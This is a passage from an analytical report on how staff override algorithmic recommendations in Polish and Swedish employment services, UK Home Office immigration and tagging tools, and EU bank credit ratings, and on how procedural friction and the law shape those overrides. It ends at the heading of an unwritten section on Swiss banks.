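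Homelessness was not on the list of obstacles, so counsellors had to decide how to record it. Some chose the nearest available answer, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Others asked further questions until they found an obstacle that was on the list. Still others made sure the person was placed in Profile III, whatever the automatic score. GISWatch reports that staff sometimes also adjusted a profile to meet the jobseeker's wishes.

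Some of this is ordinary work, since a counsellor has to pick the answer closest to what she has heard. But counsellors also sometimes adjusted inputs by choosing answers for the profile they would produce, as loan officers do with credit scores. The 2022 article describes such workarounds as invisible, so the 0.58% counts only open disagreement. The ministry could have checked its own data for these workarounds, because if they were common, unusually many scores would lie just past the boundary between two profiles.

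The interview times are better evidence of rubber-stamping than the override rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions, because 15 to 20 seconds is too short for an open question, an answer and a choice among as many as 22 options. If so, counsellors were accepting results based on information they had partly guessed. Removing the justification requirement would not have fixed this, since a counsellor who has learned little about a person has little basis for an override.

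### How the Polish system ended

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, campaigned against profiling and persuaded the Human Rights Commissioner to challenge it in the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled the law behind it unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, listed the personal data that job centres could use. The government dropped the system a year later. The Tribunal did not decide whether counsellors had enough freedom to override the system, but the system has since become an example in debates about human oversight, including in the EDPS report.

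### Three levels of friction in Sweden

Sweden's public employment service started using its profiling tool in 2020. Private firms had taken over coaching jobseekers, which left the agency's caseworkers to decide who should get it. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studies 130,705 decisions that 892 of these caseworkers made in 2022.

A jobseeker registers online and books a remote meeting. The tool uses 26 facts about the person and the local area to calculate a score for the person's chance of finding work within six months. The caseworker sees only the resulting recommendation. *Independent search* means looking for work mostly alone, with online tools. *Job search assistance* means coaching from a private firm, including help with CVs and interviews. *Intensive support* covers more demanding programmes, such as vocational training or language courses.

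The agency used the tool mainly to control who received job search assistance. When the tool recommended this assistance, the agency strongly advised caseworkers to follow the recommendation and required them to record a reason if they did not. Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance when the tool had not recommended it, but they could freely switch people between independent search and intensive support.

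Rambjer's appendix compares recommendations with decisions in a slightly larger sample of 131,363 cases. Each percentage below is a share of the cases that received the same recommendation.

| Recommendation | Caseworker chose | Requirement | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | Intensive support | None | 10,953 | 9.2% |
| Independent search | Job search assistance | Committee approval | 0 | 0% |
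| Job search assistance | Independent search | Recorded reason | 2,798 | 39.6% |
| Job search assistance | Intensive support | Recorded reason | 2,008 | 28.4% |
| Intensive support | Independent search | None | 4,034 | 73.7% |
| Intensive support | Job search assistance | Committee approval | 0 | 0% |

Rambjer's average override rate is 13.5%, but it counts only switches between independent search and a programme of either kind. It leaves out the 2,008 people whom caseworkers moved from job search assistance to intensive support. Including them raises the rate to 15.1%.

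### What the committee and the recorded reason did

Rambjer takes the zeros in the table as confirmation that caseworkers had very little ability to make these moves, but an eligibility rule blocked most of them regardless of the committee. Until September 2022, jobseekers became eligible for job search assistance only after 250 days of unemployment, and after that date the threshold was 180 days. Almost 95% of the decisions came before day 180, when the person was not yet eligible and the committee had nothing to decide. The committee may have deterred caseworkers in the remaining cases, but the data do not show how many of them wanted to make such a move.

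The effect of requiring a recorded reason is easier to study. When caseworkers did not have to record a reason, they moved people from intensive support to independent search in 74% of cases. When they did have to record one, they moved people from job search assistance to independent search in 40% of cases. At first sight, the requirement cut these overrides nearly in half.

However, people recommended for intensive support had the lowest scores, while those recommended for job search assistance had somewhat better scores but had been unemployed for at least six months. Caseworkers might have treated the two groups differently under any rules. The agency's strong advice to follow the recommendation also applied only to the second group, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the recorded reason.

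Part of the gap may also come from how Rambjer identified the decisions. The agency did not record the caseworker's final choice, so she had to infer it. If the tool recommended job search assistance, she assumed the caseworker had agreed unless a recorded reason showed a move to independent search. For the other recommendations, she checked whether the person had started a programme within three months or the caseworker had referred them to a local office. A caseworker who left someone to search alone but did not fill in the form would therefore appear to have followed the recommendation. One who agreed to intensive support would appear to have overridden it if the course started in the fourth month. Both errors make the gap between 40% and 74% look larger than it was.

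Some caseworkers probably skipped the form. The appendix shows 4,806 overrides of job search assistance, but Rambjer counts 3,161 recorded reasons. If the two figures cover exactly the same cases, which they may not, about a third of the overrides had no reason on file, although the rules required one.

Even with both recorded reasons and strong advice, whatever their exact effect, caseworkers overrode 68% of recommendations for job search assistance.

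Rambjer's data also show that a recommendation may have little effect by itself. For most jobseekers, a score just below the cut-off led to a recommendation of intensive support, and a score just above it led to a recommendation of independent search. If caseworkers had given the recommendation any weight, the share of jobseekers they left to search alone should have jumped at the cut-off. It rose smoothly instead, and Rambjer concludes that the recommendation was irrelevant to the decision in these marginal cases.

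In Kentucky, by contrast, Albright found that lenient recommendations changed judges' decisions in marginal cases. Judges had to make a contrary finding to depart from a recommendation, whereas Swedish caseworkers could switch freely between these two options, and the public was unlikely to hear about a wrong choice. This suggests that recommendations influence close cases mainly when departing from them takes effort or carries some risk for the decision-maker, though judges and caseworkers differ in many other ways.

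### What the recorded reasons contain

Caseworkers typed 86% of their reasons as free text and picked the others from a list of eight. The free-text answers had to be sorted by hand. The table covers the main reasons for moving someone from job search assistance to independent search. It compares the share of these people who found full-time work with 55.6%, the estimated share for all jobseekers if everyone had searched independently.

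| Recorded reason | Cases | Found full-time work, compared with the 55.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Already working, or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| On the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Already getting help from a transition organisation | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

(Transition organisations belong to employers' associations and unions, and help people who have lost their jobs.)

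Most of these overrides came from eligibility rules rather than disagreement about the person's prospects. Under the agency's guidelines, people generally could not get job search assistance if they sat on a company board, had help from a transition organisation, or already had a job or would soon start one. Those three reasons account for 73% of the cases in the table. The tool had not taken these rules into account, so caseworkers applied them through overrides, much as federal probation officers did with their policy overrides. Making the form longer to reduce the override rate would mainly have burdened staff who were following the guidelines.

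Only the 502 cases with a "good chance of finding work" test whether caseworkers could predict better than the tool. About 62% of these people found full-time work, so the caseworkers seem to have noticed something the tool missed. Rambjer suggests that having to justify the override may have made them more careful. That is plausible, but the data contain no similar overrides made without a reason to compare these with. The result is also fragile. In a separate comparison of 69 such cases, 35% of people found full-time work when their caseworker generally sorted people less well than the algorithm, and 56% did when their caseworker sorted them better. Neither figure is clearly above the 55.6%.

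People who declined the programme did worst, with only about 24% finding full-time work. Caseworkers had to listen when jobseekers objected but could still assign them to the programme, and those who refused could lose benefits. In these cases, the form recorded a weak reason for leaving someone without help but did not stop the override. To stop it, someone would have had to read the reason before the decision took effect.

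### Whether Swedish overrides improved decisions

Rambjer first asks how well caseworkers chose the people who could manage alone. If two people sort the same jobseekers and each leaves 87% of them to search alone, the better sorter is the one whose solo searchers find more jobs. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows how the people in programmes would have done on their own.

She gets around this with a method from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of judges. The booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, so each caseworker sees a similar mix of people. Some caseworkers leave nearly everyone above a certain score to search alone, while others leave fewer. Rambjer plots the share each caseworker leaves alone against the employment rate of those people, fits a line and extends it to 100%. The line's value at 100% estimates what share of people above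 that score would have found work if all of them had searched alone, as the algorithm recommended.

By this measure, 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. On average, employment among the people left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had followed the algorithm's ranking. If a caseworker leaves 870 out of 1,000 people to search alone, that group will include about 11 fewer people who find work. This does not mean that overrides left 11 more people out of work, because the caseworker and the algorithm would have put different people in the group.

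The caseworkers' choices still beat random assignment by 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 points for the algorithm's ranking. The agency had already reduced the algorithm's advantage over random assignment from 2.8 points to 1.8 before any caseworker saw a recommendation, by applying cut-offs that changed with the length of unemployment.

Sorting people by need is only one aim, since a programme may help someone with moderate prospects more than someone with very poor ones. So Rambjer also compares total employment among the clients of caseworkers who overrode more or less often. Going from no overrides to the average rate lowered full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points. After twelve months, the estimated effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Some programmes may take longer than a year to raise employment.

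These results suggest that overrides are generally harmful, but they provide little evidence on whether friction improves them. Of the overrides in Rambjer's average rate, 84% were switches between independent search and intensive support, which required no recorded reason. These switches could account for all the harm she finds, and the overrides with a recorded reason could have been harmless or even useful. Her separate estimates of the effects of moves into and out of programmes are too imprecise to support a conclusion.

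Caseworkers may also have pursued aims that were not built into the algorithm. It recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, a gap that Rambjer finds larger than their job prospects justified. After the caseworkers' decisions, the shares were 15.3% and 12.7%. The gap narrowed mainly because caseworkers sent more natives to programmes. Natives' employment fell as caseworkers overrode more recommendations, while immigrants' employment did not change measurably. Whether the narrower gap justified the lower employment among natives depends on how much the agency values equal access. Caseworkers may also have considered what jobseekers wanted, which an employment rate does not measure.

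Finally, the official procedure allowed caseworkers to correct the information about a person and rerun the tool. The recommendation changed in 5% of the first meetings that followed an online profiling. Many of these changes surely came from honest corrections, but a caseworker could in principle have adjusted the inputs to get someone into job search assistance without asking the committee.

Sweden dropped the committee rule in April 2023 and let caseworkers override any recommendation without outside approval. In the same month, the agency introduced a new algorithm that was more accurate and showed caseworkers which facts had influenced the prediction most. An increase in moves into job search assistance could therefore come from the end of the committee rule or from the new algorithm.

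### Why the two countries' rates differ

Polish counsellors overrode 0.58% of results, while Swedish caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations, about 23 times the Polish rate. Having to type a reason cannot explain this gap by itself, because Swedish caseworkers also had to give reasons for overriding recommendations for job search assistance, and they overrode those in 68% of cases.

A Polish counsellor was responsible for many unemployed people and often had about five minutes to profile each of them. Swedish caseworkers mainly assessed people and decided on programmes. Private firms did the coaching and a separate unit monitored the job search, so the caseworkers probably had more time to find out what the tool had missed and write it down.

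The categories also had different consequences. In Sweden, the caseworker's choice normally decided whether the person entered a programme. In Poland, the profile only determined what the person could apply for, and counsellors later chose who got a place. A Polish counsellor who thought that someone in Profile II needed no help could therefore leave the profile alone and offer the place to someone else. If someone in Profile I needed more help, the office could offer Profile II services without changing the profile. A Swedish caseworker with similar doubts would usually have had to override the recommendation.

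The two rates also count different things. The Polish figure counts only logged profile changes, so it excludes any judgement by counsellors that shaped the answers. Rambjer inferred the Swedish figure mostly from what happened to people afterwards, so it includes overrides that nobody recorded. Counting only the Swedish agency's 3,161 recorded reasons would have given an override rate of about 2.4% and missed roughly five out of every six overrides.

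## Written reasons to reject and one click to accept in UK immigration enforcement

Swedish caseworkers had to record a reason for only some overrides, but UK Home Office caseworkers must give one whenever they reject a recommendation from a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). They never have to give a reason for accepting one. IPIC recommends enforcement steps against people who may have no right to stay in the country, so rejecting a recommendation usually means sparing someone a step such as detention. The Home Office's rule therefore mostly adds work to lenient decisions, whereas New Jersey's required reasons for both lenient and harsh departures.

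Much of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from heavily redacted Home Office manuals that campaigners and lawyers obtained through freedom of information requests. Privacy International, a campaign group, describes the manuals in detail in *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), its complaint to the data protection regulator. Because the group is arguing that the Home Office is breaking the law, its account of the screens and steps is more reliable than its view of how carefully staff use them, on which there is very little data.

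### What IPIC recommends

IPIC uses "business rules", not machine learning. The rules include or exclude people who meet set conditions, and the software lists the resulting cases in order of priority. The rules use facts such as nationality, criminal record, past detention, signs of vulnerability, and barriers to removal like a pending asylum claim. The Home Office piloted the first three rules in 2016 and has added more since 2019.

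A manager sets up a work group for one kind of enforcement action and assigns caseworkers to it. (In IPIC, a manager is anyone with manager-level access, whatever their rank.) For some kinds of action, filters can move people of a certain age or nationality to the front of the queue. In its equality assessment, the Home Office mentioned using the filters to find people for charter flights. Caseworkers see only the people the rules select, so their review can catch someone wrongly included but not someone wrongly left out.

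The stakes vary between groups. Many people on immigration bail must check in regularly at a reporting centre, and one set of rules identifies those whom officers might detain when they arrive. Another set identifies people whose details the Home Office may share with the benefits department or with the health service, which can then charge them for treatment.

### Accepting, rejecting and putting on hold

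The caseworker opens a case and sees tabs for personal details, documents, reporting, barriers to removal, harm, family and vulnerability. In returns cases, where she is preparing someone for removal from the UK, she must also check the Home Office's main case databases before deciding whether the recommendation is appropriate.

If she accepts it, she does not have to explain why. If she rejects it, she has to choose an answer from a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case". The Home Office has withheld all the answers except "reason not listed". She can then add an explanation in an optional text box. She also has to update other Home Office systems so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again.

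A caseworker who is unsure can put the case on hold, for instance to ask a manager or request a file, but this also requires a reason from a menu. Accepting the recommendation is therefore the only option that doesn't require a reason.

Privacy International found the same imbalance in all six types of case it examined, but the amount of writing required differs. In returns cases and cases of people refused under the EU Settlement Scheme, staff only have to pick a reason from the menu. In sanctions cases, where the Home Office shares people's details with other agencies, staff apparently have to write an explanation if their reason is not on the menu. Sanctions cases also have no hold option, so a caseworker with doubts must still accept or reject the recommendation.

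| Type of case | What the action involves | Checks required before the first decision | Time to change an acceptance | Time to change a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Preparing for removal | IPIC and the case databases | 5 days | 20 days |
| Refused by the EU Settlement Scheme | Withheld | None specified | Until the next weekly batch | Until the next weekly batch |
| Digital reporting | Checking in digitally | Personal details | 5 days | 20 days |
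| Reporting centres | Detention, voluntary departure or emergency travel documents | None specified | 5 days | 20 days |
| People who have absconded | Withheld | IPIC and the case databases | 5 days | 20 days |
| Sanctions | Sharing details with other agencies | IPIC and other databases | Unclear | Unclear |

Staff have four times as long to reverse a lenient decision (rejecthe recommendation) as a harsh one (accepting it), which Privacy International treats as another nudge towards accepting. But the Home Office could have a practical reason for the difference, since an accepted case has to move on to the next step and a rejected one does not. A more serious problem seems to be that, for people whom officers may detain at a reporting centre, the manual shows caseworkers the same tabs as in returns cases but does not explain how to review the recommendation.

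### The work that follows a decision

The menu takes only a few seconds, so the work that follows may matter more. A caseworker who rejects a returns case has to update other systems. Accepting a recommendation can also create work. The Home Office says acceptance does not make the action happen, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. In digital reporting cases, for example, they must set the person up through a separate process.

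The first section's model can include both kinds of work. If rejecting leads to *r* points of work for the caseworker and accepting leads to *a* points, she rejects when 20*p* − 10 > *r* − *a*. Suppose *r* is 4. If accepting leads to no work, she rejects only when she thinks the chance of an error is above 0.7. The threshold falls to 0.55 if accepting leads to 3 points of work, and to 0.45 if it leads to 5. In the last case the procedure favours rejection, even though only rejection requires a reason.

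These numbers are invented, and the real values probably vary with the type of case and who does the work. If a colleague enters the accepted actions, a is close to zero for the caseworker who decides. Even if she enters them herself, a form she has to fill in now may put her off more than a task she can postpone. To find out whether the whole procedure encourages staff to accept or reject recommendations, somebody would have to time both paths from the first click to the last entry.

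### No targets, but a warning about rejections

The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's position in an earlier dispute with Privacy International over the withheld passages. The Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, which a member of staff considers and then accepts or rejects. It also said that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate, and sets no targets for either choice.

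The ICO accepted this account and let the Home Office keep the passages secret. But the case was about whether releasing them would help people evade immigration controls, and the ICO did not rule on whether the human review met data protection law.

The lack of targets removes one common source of pressure, but staff may still think that rejections attract attention. Under the manual's instructions for sanctions cases, managers should alert the team responsible for the business rules if "too many cases have been rejected", though the manual doesn't specify a number. Alerting the team is sensible, because a run of rejections may mean that a rule is faulty. Minnesota's probation policy similarly used a threshold for reviewing overrides. But a run of acceptances may mean that caseworkers have stopped checking the cases, and Privacy International describes no equivalent instruction for that.

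Managers of sanctions cases check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases, and they can reverse either. This is fairer than auditing only the overrides. Home Office managers told inspectors, who reported in 2021, that staff sampled 100 cases a month. If 2% of cases were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one. The check can reveal a faulty rule, but it does little for someone whose case is not in the sample. The managers also described a separate manual check, made before another department considered a sanction, to confirm that the person's status had not changed.

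Privacy International argues that the imbalance encourages rubber-stamping, especially when the Home Office is trying to clear a backlog. It also objects that the manuals give caseworkers hardly any help with difficult judgements. To detain someone lawfully, officials must weigh how long removal is likely to take, the risk to the public and the person's vulnerabilities. The manuals list databases to consult but do not explain what caseworkers should look for in them or how to weigh what they find.

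The complaint cites case files that the law firm Duncan Lewis obtained for its clients. The details are confidential, but Privacy International says that the rejections in the files concerned clear-cut obstacles, such as a missing travel document. This is what one would expect if the procedure discouraged all but the most certain rejections, or if the rules usually selected suitable people and failed mainly when a document was missing. One firm's clients are too narrow a sample to tell which explanation is right.

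The two sides also disagree about how much IPIC matters. The Home Office says it merely shows which case a caseworker should move forward next. It also argues that people who knew the criteria could get themselves treated as a low priority. Privacy International replies that there would be no point in gaming the tool if its recommendations did not affect what happened to people. It accepts that IPIC does not, strictly speaking, decide on removal, bail conditions or permission to stay, but says that an accepted recommendation can lead to detention.

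Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025 and asked the ICO to make the Home Office stop using the tool or bring it into line with the law.

### A higher acceptance rate without a figure

The Home Office has not published the share of recommendations that caseworkers accept, though its evaluation of the IPIC pilot found an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems. Privacy International cites this to support its argument about nudges, but the increase could equally be a sign that the tool worked.

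If 50 of every 100 cases put to caseworkers were suitable for action under the old system, and IPIC raised this to 70, caseworkers who examined every file properly would accept 70% instead of 50%. The acceptance rate would rise by the same amount if IPIC's cases were no better but caseworkers also accepted 20 unsuitable ones in every 100. The evaluation's phrase fits both explanations, and would still fit both if it included a figure, so the effect of the design is unmeasured.

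The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejecting a case, and it recommended changing the list. The Home Office says it collects the reasons to find faults in the rules and the data, but "not listed" is little help with that. The juvenile detention officers similarly recorded most of their reasons as "other". In both cases, the menu added a step but produced little information.

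The Home Office could probably calculate acceptance rates quickly, because managers can already generate reports on IPIC activity for periods of up to six months. Comparing the six types of case would not show the effect of the design, because all of them require a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Home Office could instead randomly choose some work groups and require a short reason for acceptances too. It could then compare these groups with the rest on how often they accepted recommendations and how many accepted cases later failed because of a barrier already on file. If requiring the extra reason reduced both, caseworkers had been accepting cases under the old design that they could have stopped. If it reduced acceptances but not failures, it might only have led staff to reject good recommendations to reduce their typing.

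### The electronic tagging tool

The same complaint covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office began using in November 2022. It helped caseworkers with quarterly reviews of foreign offenders who wear GPS ankle tags while on immigration bail. A red result recommended keeping the ankle tag, and a green one recommended switching to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner. The tool could not recommend ending tracking, much as the US detention tool lost its option to recommend release.

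The approval rules also favoured the ankle tag. If a caseworker thought someone's vulnerability justified a move to the handheld device, she was asked on the form to confirm that a sufficiently senior official had made the request. An authorising officer also had to approve a move to the handheld device and could send the case back. A caseworker who kept someone on an ankle tag seems to have received only the result of a quality check and perhaps some feedback.

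The tool also used the person's offence to calculate a harm score, and this score set the minimum time they had to wear an ankle tag. Caseworkers had to check that this time had passed, but Privacy International found no way for them to change the score. They could reject the tool's final recommendation, though the Home Office withheld the screen that showed what happened after a rejection.

Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews and ended monitoring in 0.9% of them, or about 16 cases. This figure leaves out decisions to reject a red result and move someone to a handheld device, or to reject a green one and keep the ankle tag, so it is not the override rate. The low figure may also be largely due to the law, which requires the Home Office to tag people facing deportation unless this would be impractical or breach their human rights. It would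 probably end monitoring in few cases even without the tool.

The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made reviews more efficient. But in May 2024 it wrote to one man's solicitors that staff had entered his details into a "support tool" during a review.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept after Brexit and has since amended, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. An organisation can also avoid the restriction by having a person make the decision, so the protection depends largely on what that person must do.

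Under guidelines that European data protection regulators published in 2018, human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal used similar criteria in 2023 in a case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had looked into the fraud signals, but the court decided that this was little more than a "symbolic act", because the staff had not examined all the relevant information, the drivers had no chance to respond and Uber had not shown that the reviewers were suitably trained.

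None of these criteria compares the effort of accepting with the effort of rejecting. An IPIC caseworker who has to pick a reason from a menu to reject a recommendation still has the authority to reject it. Privacy International therefore relies mainly on the same points as in the Uber case and also asks the ICO to take the nudges into account.

The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023 offers another way to account for friction in the assessment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score to a bank, which then refused a loan. The bank made the final decision, but a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision because the bank relied on it so heavily. This test depends on how reviewers use a score in practice, so it would capture the effect of anything that discouraged them from departing from it.

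By that standard, Poland's override rate of 0.58% would count against the job centres, while Kentucky's median judge, who overrode nearly two thirds of lenient recommendations, clearly did not simply follow the score. But the test has the same weakness as any override rate, because careful reviewers of an accurate tool also seldom override it. The judgment does not bind the UK, though Privacy International wants the ICO to follow it. Without an acceptance rate for IPIC's recommendations, the ICO could not apply the test to them anyway.

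The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions, as long as people can find out about them, respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, so it matters whether IPIC involves profiling. The Home Office told the ICO that it does not, but accepted in its own data protection assessment that it does, and that the outcome could have legal or similarly significant effects.

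A caseworker could have the real authority that the ICO's draft guidance calls for and still face extra work whenever she disagreed with a recommendation. The 2025 Act lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so without a new statute they could add a rule on how much effort it takes to reject a recommendation compared with accepting one.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not apply to the Home Office, but it deals with overrides more directly. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, though it does not require overriding to be as easy as accepting either. The EU data protection supervisor's advice on protecting operators from repercussions comes closer to this, but it covers only the personal risk of an override, not the time it takes.

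One part of Article 14 does make accepting harder. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on camera, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Any one of them can reject the match, so accepting takes more work than rejecting, the reverse of IPIC. However, EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

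## Second approval and monitored overrides in bank lending

The Home Office collects reasons for rejecting IPIC's recommendations but has not published how often staff reject them. EU banks that rate borrowers with their own models must record every override and check how those loans turned out. A missed payment is a clearer outcome than most public agencies have, so researchers have been able to use bank data to test second approval and measure input adjustment.

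### Cutoffs and the two kinds of override

A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, based on facts such as income, debts and payment history. Many lenders set a cutoff and normally refuse anyone who scores below it. Suppose a loan earns the bank €400 if the borrower repays and costs it €6,000 if he defaults. Lending breaks even when the chance of default is 6.25%, because the expected gain and the expected loss are then both €375. The bank therefore sets its cutoff at the score that corresponds to this risk.

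A loan officer makes a *low-side override* when she approves an applicant below the cutoff, and a *high-side override* when she refuses one above it. Suppose an applicant's score implies an 8% risk of default, but she has seen his new permanent job contract, which the score leaves out. Approving him earns the bank €144 on average if his true risk is 4%, but loses it €112 if the score is right.

The bank can check low-side overrides by waiting to see how many of the loans default. If officers approve 200 applicants with a predicted risk of 8% and only 10 default, the bank makes €16,000 on loans it would have refused based on the score. This doesn't prove that the officers chose well, because the score may overestimate the risk for everyone in that range. To find out, the bank would have to approve some applicants below the cutoff at random and compare their default rate with that of the applicants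 the officers chose.

A bank learns almost nothing from high-side overrides, in which an officer rejects an applicant whose score qualifies for a loan, because an applicant without a loan cannot default on it. The bank could check whether rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but those who found another lender may have been the safer ones. A review based on defaults therefore identifies officers who were too lenient but not those who were too strict, much as the public sees a judge's mistaken releases but not the unnecessary detentions.

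Most agencies have less evidence than this. In Allegheny County, dismissed calls did not lead to a visit, and Poland's profiling tool made no prediction that could be checked later.

### What bank supervisors require

Large EU banks may use their own models to rate borrowers, and these ratings help determine how much capital the banks must hold to absorb losses. A better rating usually means less capital, so supervisors watch overrides of the rating even when the bank would have granted the loan anyway.

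Under Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank must document when staff may override a model's inputs or outputs and who approves these overrides. It must record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the overridden loans perform, including the results for each person. Banks take overrides into account before calibration, the step that matches each rating grade to a default rate. If officers move weak borrowers into a good grade, that grade's measured default rate should rise, and the bank may have to hold more capital for all borrowers in it.

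Checking each officer's overrides goes further than any of the procedures in courts or job centres, but it requires many overrides per officer. Suppose a bank has 100 equally skilled officers, each making 30 overrides a year on loans with a 5% risk of default. By chance, about 21 officers would see no defaults and about six would see four or more, which could be mistaken for a difference in skill.

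The EBA's guidelines also treat changes to a model's input data as overrides. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) reproduces a section of the guidelines that lists three places where staff may use judgement: answering a model's qualitative questions, overriding its inputs and overriding its outputs. A bank that followed the guidelines would count some of the input adjustment that Poland's 0.58% left out.

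Under the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), banks should record the reason for each override, choosing from a set list if possible. (PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.) Staff may raise a risk estimate by any amount, but the bank must limit how far they can lower one. Each bank also sets a maximum override rate for each model. Unlike the caps in probation, this maximum comes with an instruction to improve the model if staff override it often.

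A regulation from the European Commission (2022) sets out how supervisors assess whether banks meet the requirements for internal ratings. The UK kept the EU articles after Brexit, but the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is replacing them with new rules in the PRA Rulebook from 1 January 2027.

In the United States, examiners expect lenders with cutoffs to track both kinds of override, because frequent overrides may mean the score no longer works or staff are ignoring it. The fair-lending procedures that US bank regulators have shared since 2009 also list signs that a lender may be treating applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. These include unclear rules on overriding credit scores, loan files without reasons for exceptions, relatively high override rates, and pay based on loan volume. For example, if officers approved 6% of white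 applicants below the cutoff but only 2% of Black applicants with the same scores, the overrides could be discriminatory even if the score was not.

In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another. The warning signs about overrides concern disparate treatment, which is still illegal and still covered by examinations.

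### A risk manager's approval for mortgages

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) tested what a second approver adds, using 76,372 mortgage applications to a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The loan officer entered facts about the applicant and the property. The software then calculated a rating (1 was the best) and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value).

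The officer could approve "green" applications without a second approval. "Yellow" ones, with a poor rating or a high loan-to-value ratio, needed approval from a risk manager, and the bank rejected the few "red" ones outright. The risk manager worked in another office, read the documents, spoke to the officer but never to the applicant, and usually decided within a day or two. The officer could reject an applicant without approval, so the rule made only lending harder.

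At first, only loans for more than the property's value needed a second approval. In May 2009 the bank extended the rule to ratings 6 to 8 when the loan was 90–100% of the property's value, and to rating 8 when it was 72–90%. The change let Berg measure the effect in two ways.

The first method compared loans that the change affected with loans that it did not. Default rates had followed similar trends in both groups until May 2009, when they dropped abruptly in the affected group. Relative to the other loans, the odds of default within two years fell by almost 60%.

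The second was to compare loans on either side of the new threshold. Among loans for 90–100% of the property's value, 4.36% of those rated 5 defaulted, compared with 2.54% of those with the worse rating of 6. There was no such drop before the bank introduced the threshold. After allowing for the normal rise in risk from one grade to the next, Berg estimates that the risk manager's involvement cut the default rate by 2.8 percentage points.

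Officers might have avoided the risk manager by changing an applicant's data until the application turned green. If they did this mainly for their worst applicants, it would make the loans they approved alone look worse and exaggerate the benefit of the risk manager's approval. Berg could see the data officers first entered and repeated the analysis using the rating those data produced. The estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 points.

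### Why the second approver helped

The probation supervisors who approved harmful overrides shared most of their officers' incentives, but at the bank Berg studied, risk managers and loan officers had opposing incentives. The bank paid loan officers for volume. It paid risk managers a fixed salary and blamed them if too many loans defaulted. In one case, a risk manager refused a loan for an old house because nobody had budgeted for the repairs it plainly needed, which the loan officer had an incentive to overlook.

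The benefit was about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, so greater experience does not seem to explain the result. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against making someone a saint. The devil's advocate knew no more about the candidate than anyone else. The Church rarely rejected candidates, because the prospect of his objections made people careful about whom they proposed. Similarly, a loan officer may not submit an application that she expects the risk manager to refuse, which is the screening effect of friction described in the first section.

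Risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they saw. Suppose that, without them, five in every 100 borrowers near the threshold would have defaulted, and that refusing 20 applicants halves the default rate among the other 80 to 2.5%. Two of those 80 would then default, so the 20 refused would include the other three defaulters, a rate of 15%. Berg gives this figure, but Berg's formula assumes that a third of applicants drop out, based on the lower share of yellow applications that end in a loan, and yields 10%.

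Both figures suggest that the refusals made financial sense. Spread over two years, the figures equal a default rate of 5–7.5% a year. The bank expected to recover about 69% of the money on a typical yellow loan, which leaves a yearly loss of 1.6–2.3%, compared with a profit margin of roughly 1%. Some of the refused applicants would have repaid, but they can't be identified from Berg's data.

Berg compared lending that involved a risk manager with lending by loan officers who were paid by volume and decided alone, so the study doesn't show whether a stricter cutoff would have worked as well. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, suggests that it might have. Algorithmic underwriting led to 6.8% lower default rates and 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting, and the gap was wider at thresholds where staff had more reason to act against the lender's interests.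 A second approver may therefore be useful mainly because the bank's incentives encourage the first one to approve bad loans.

### Inflated ratings in Swiss banks

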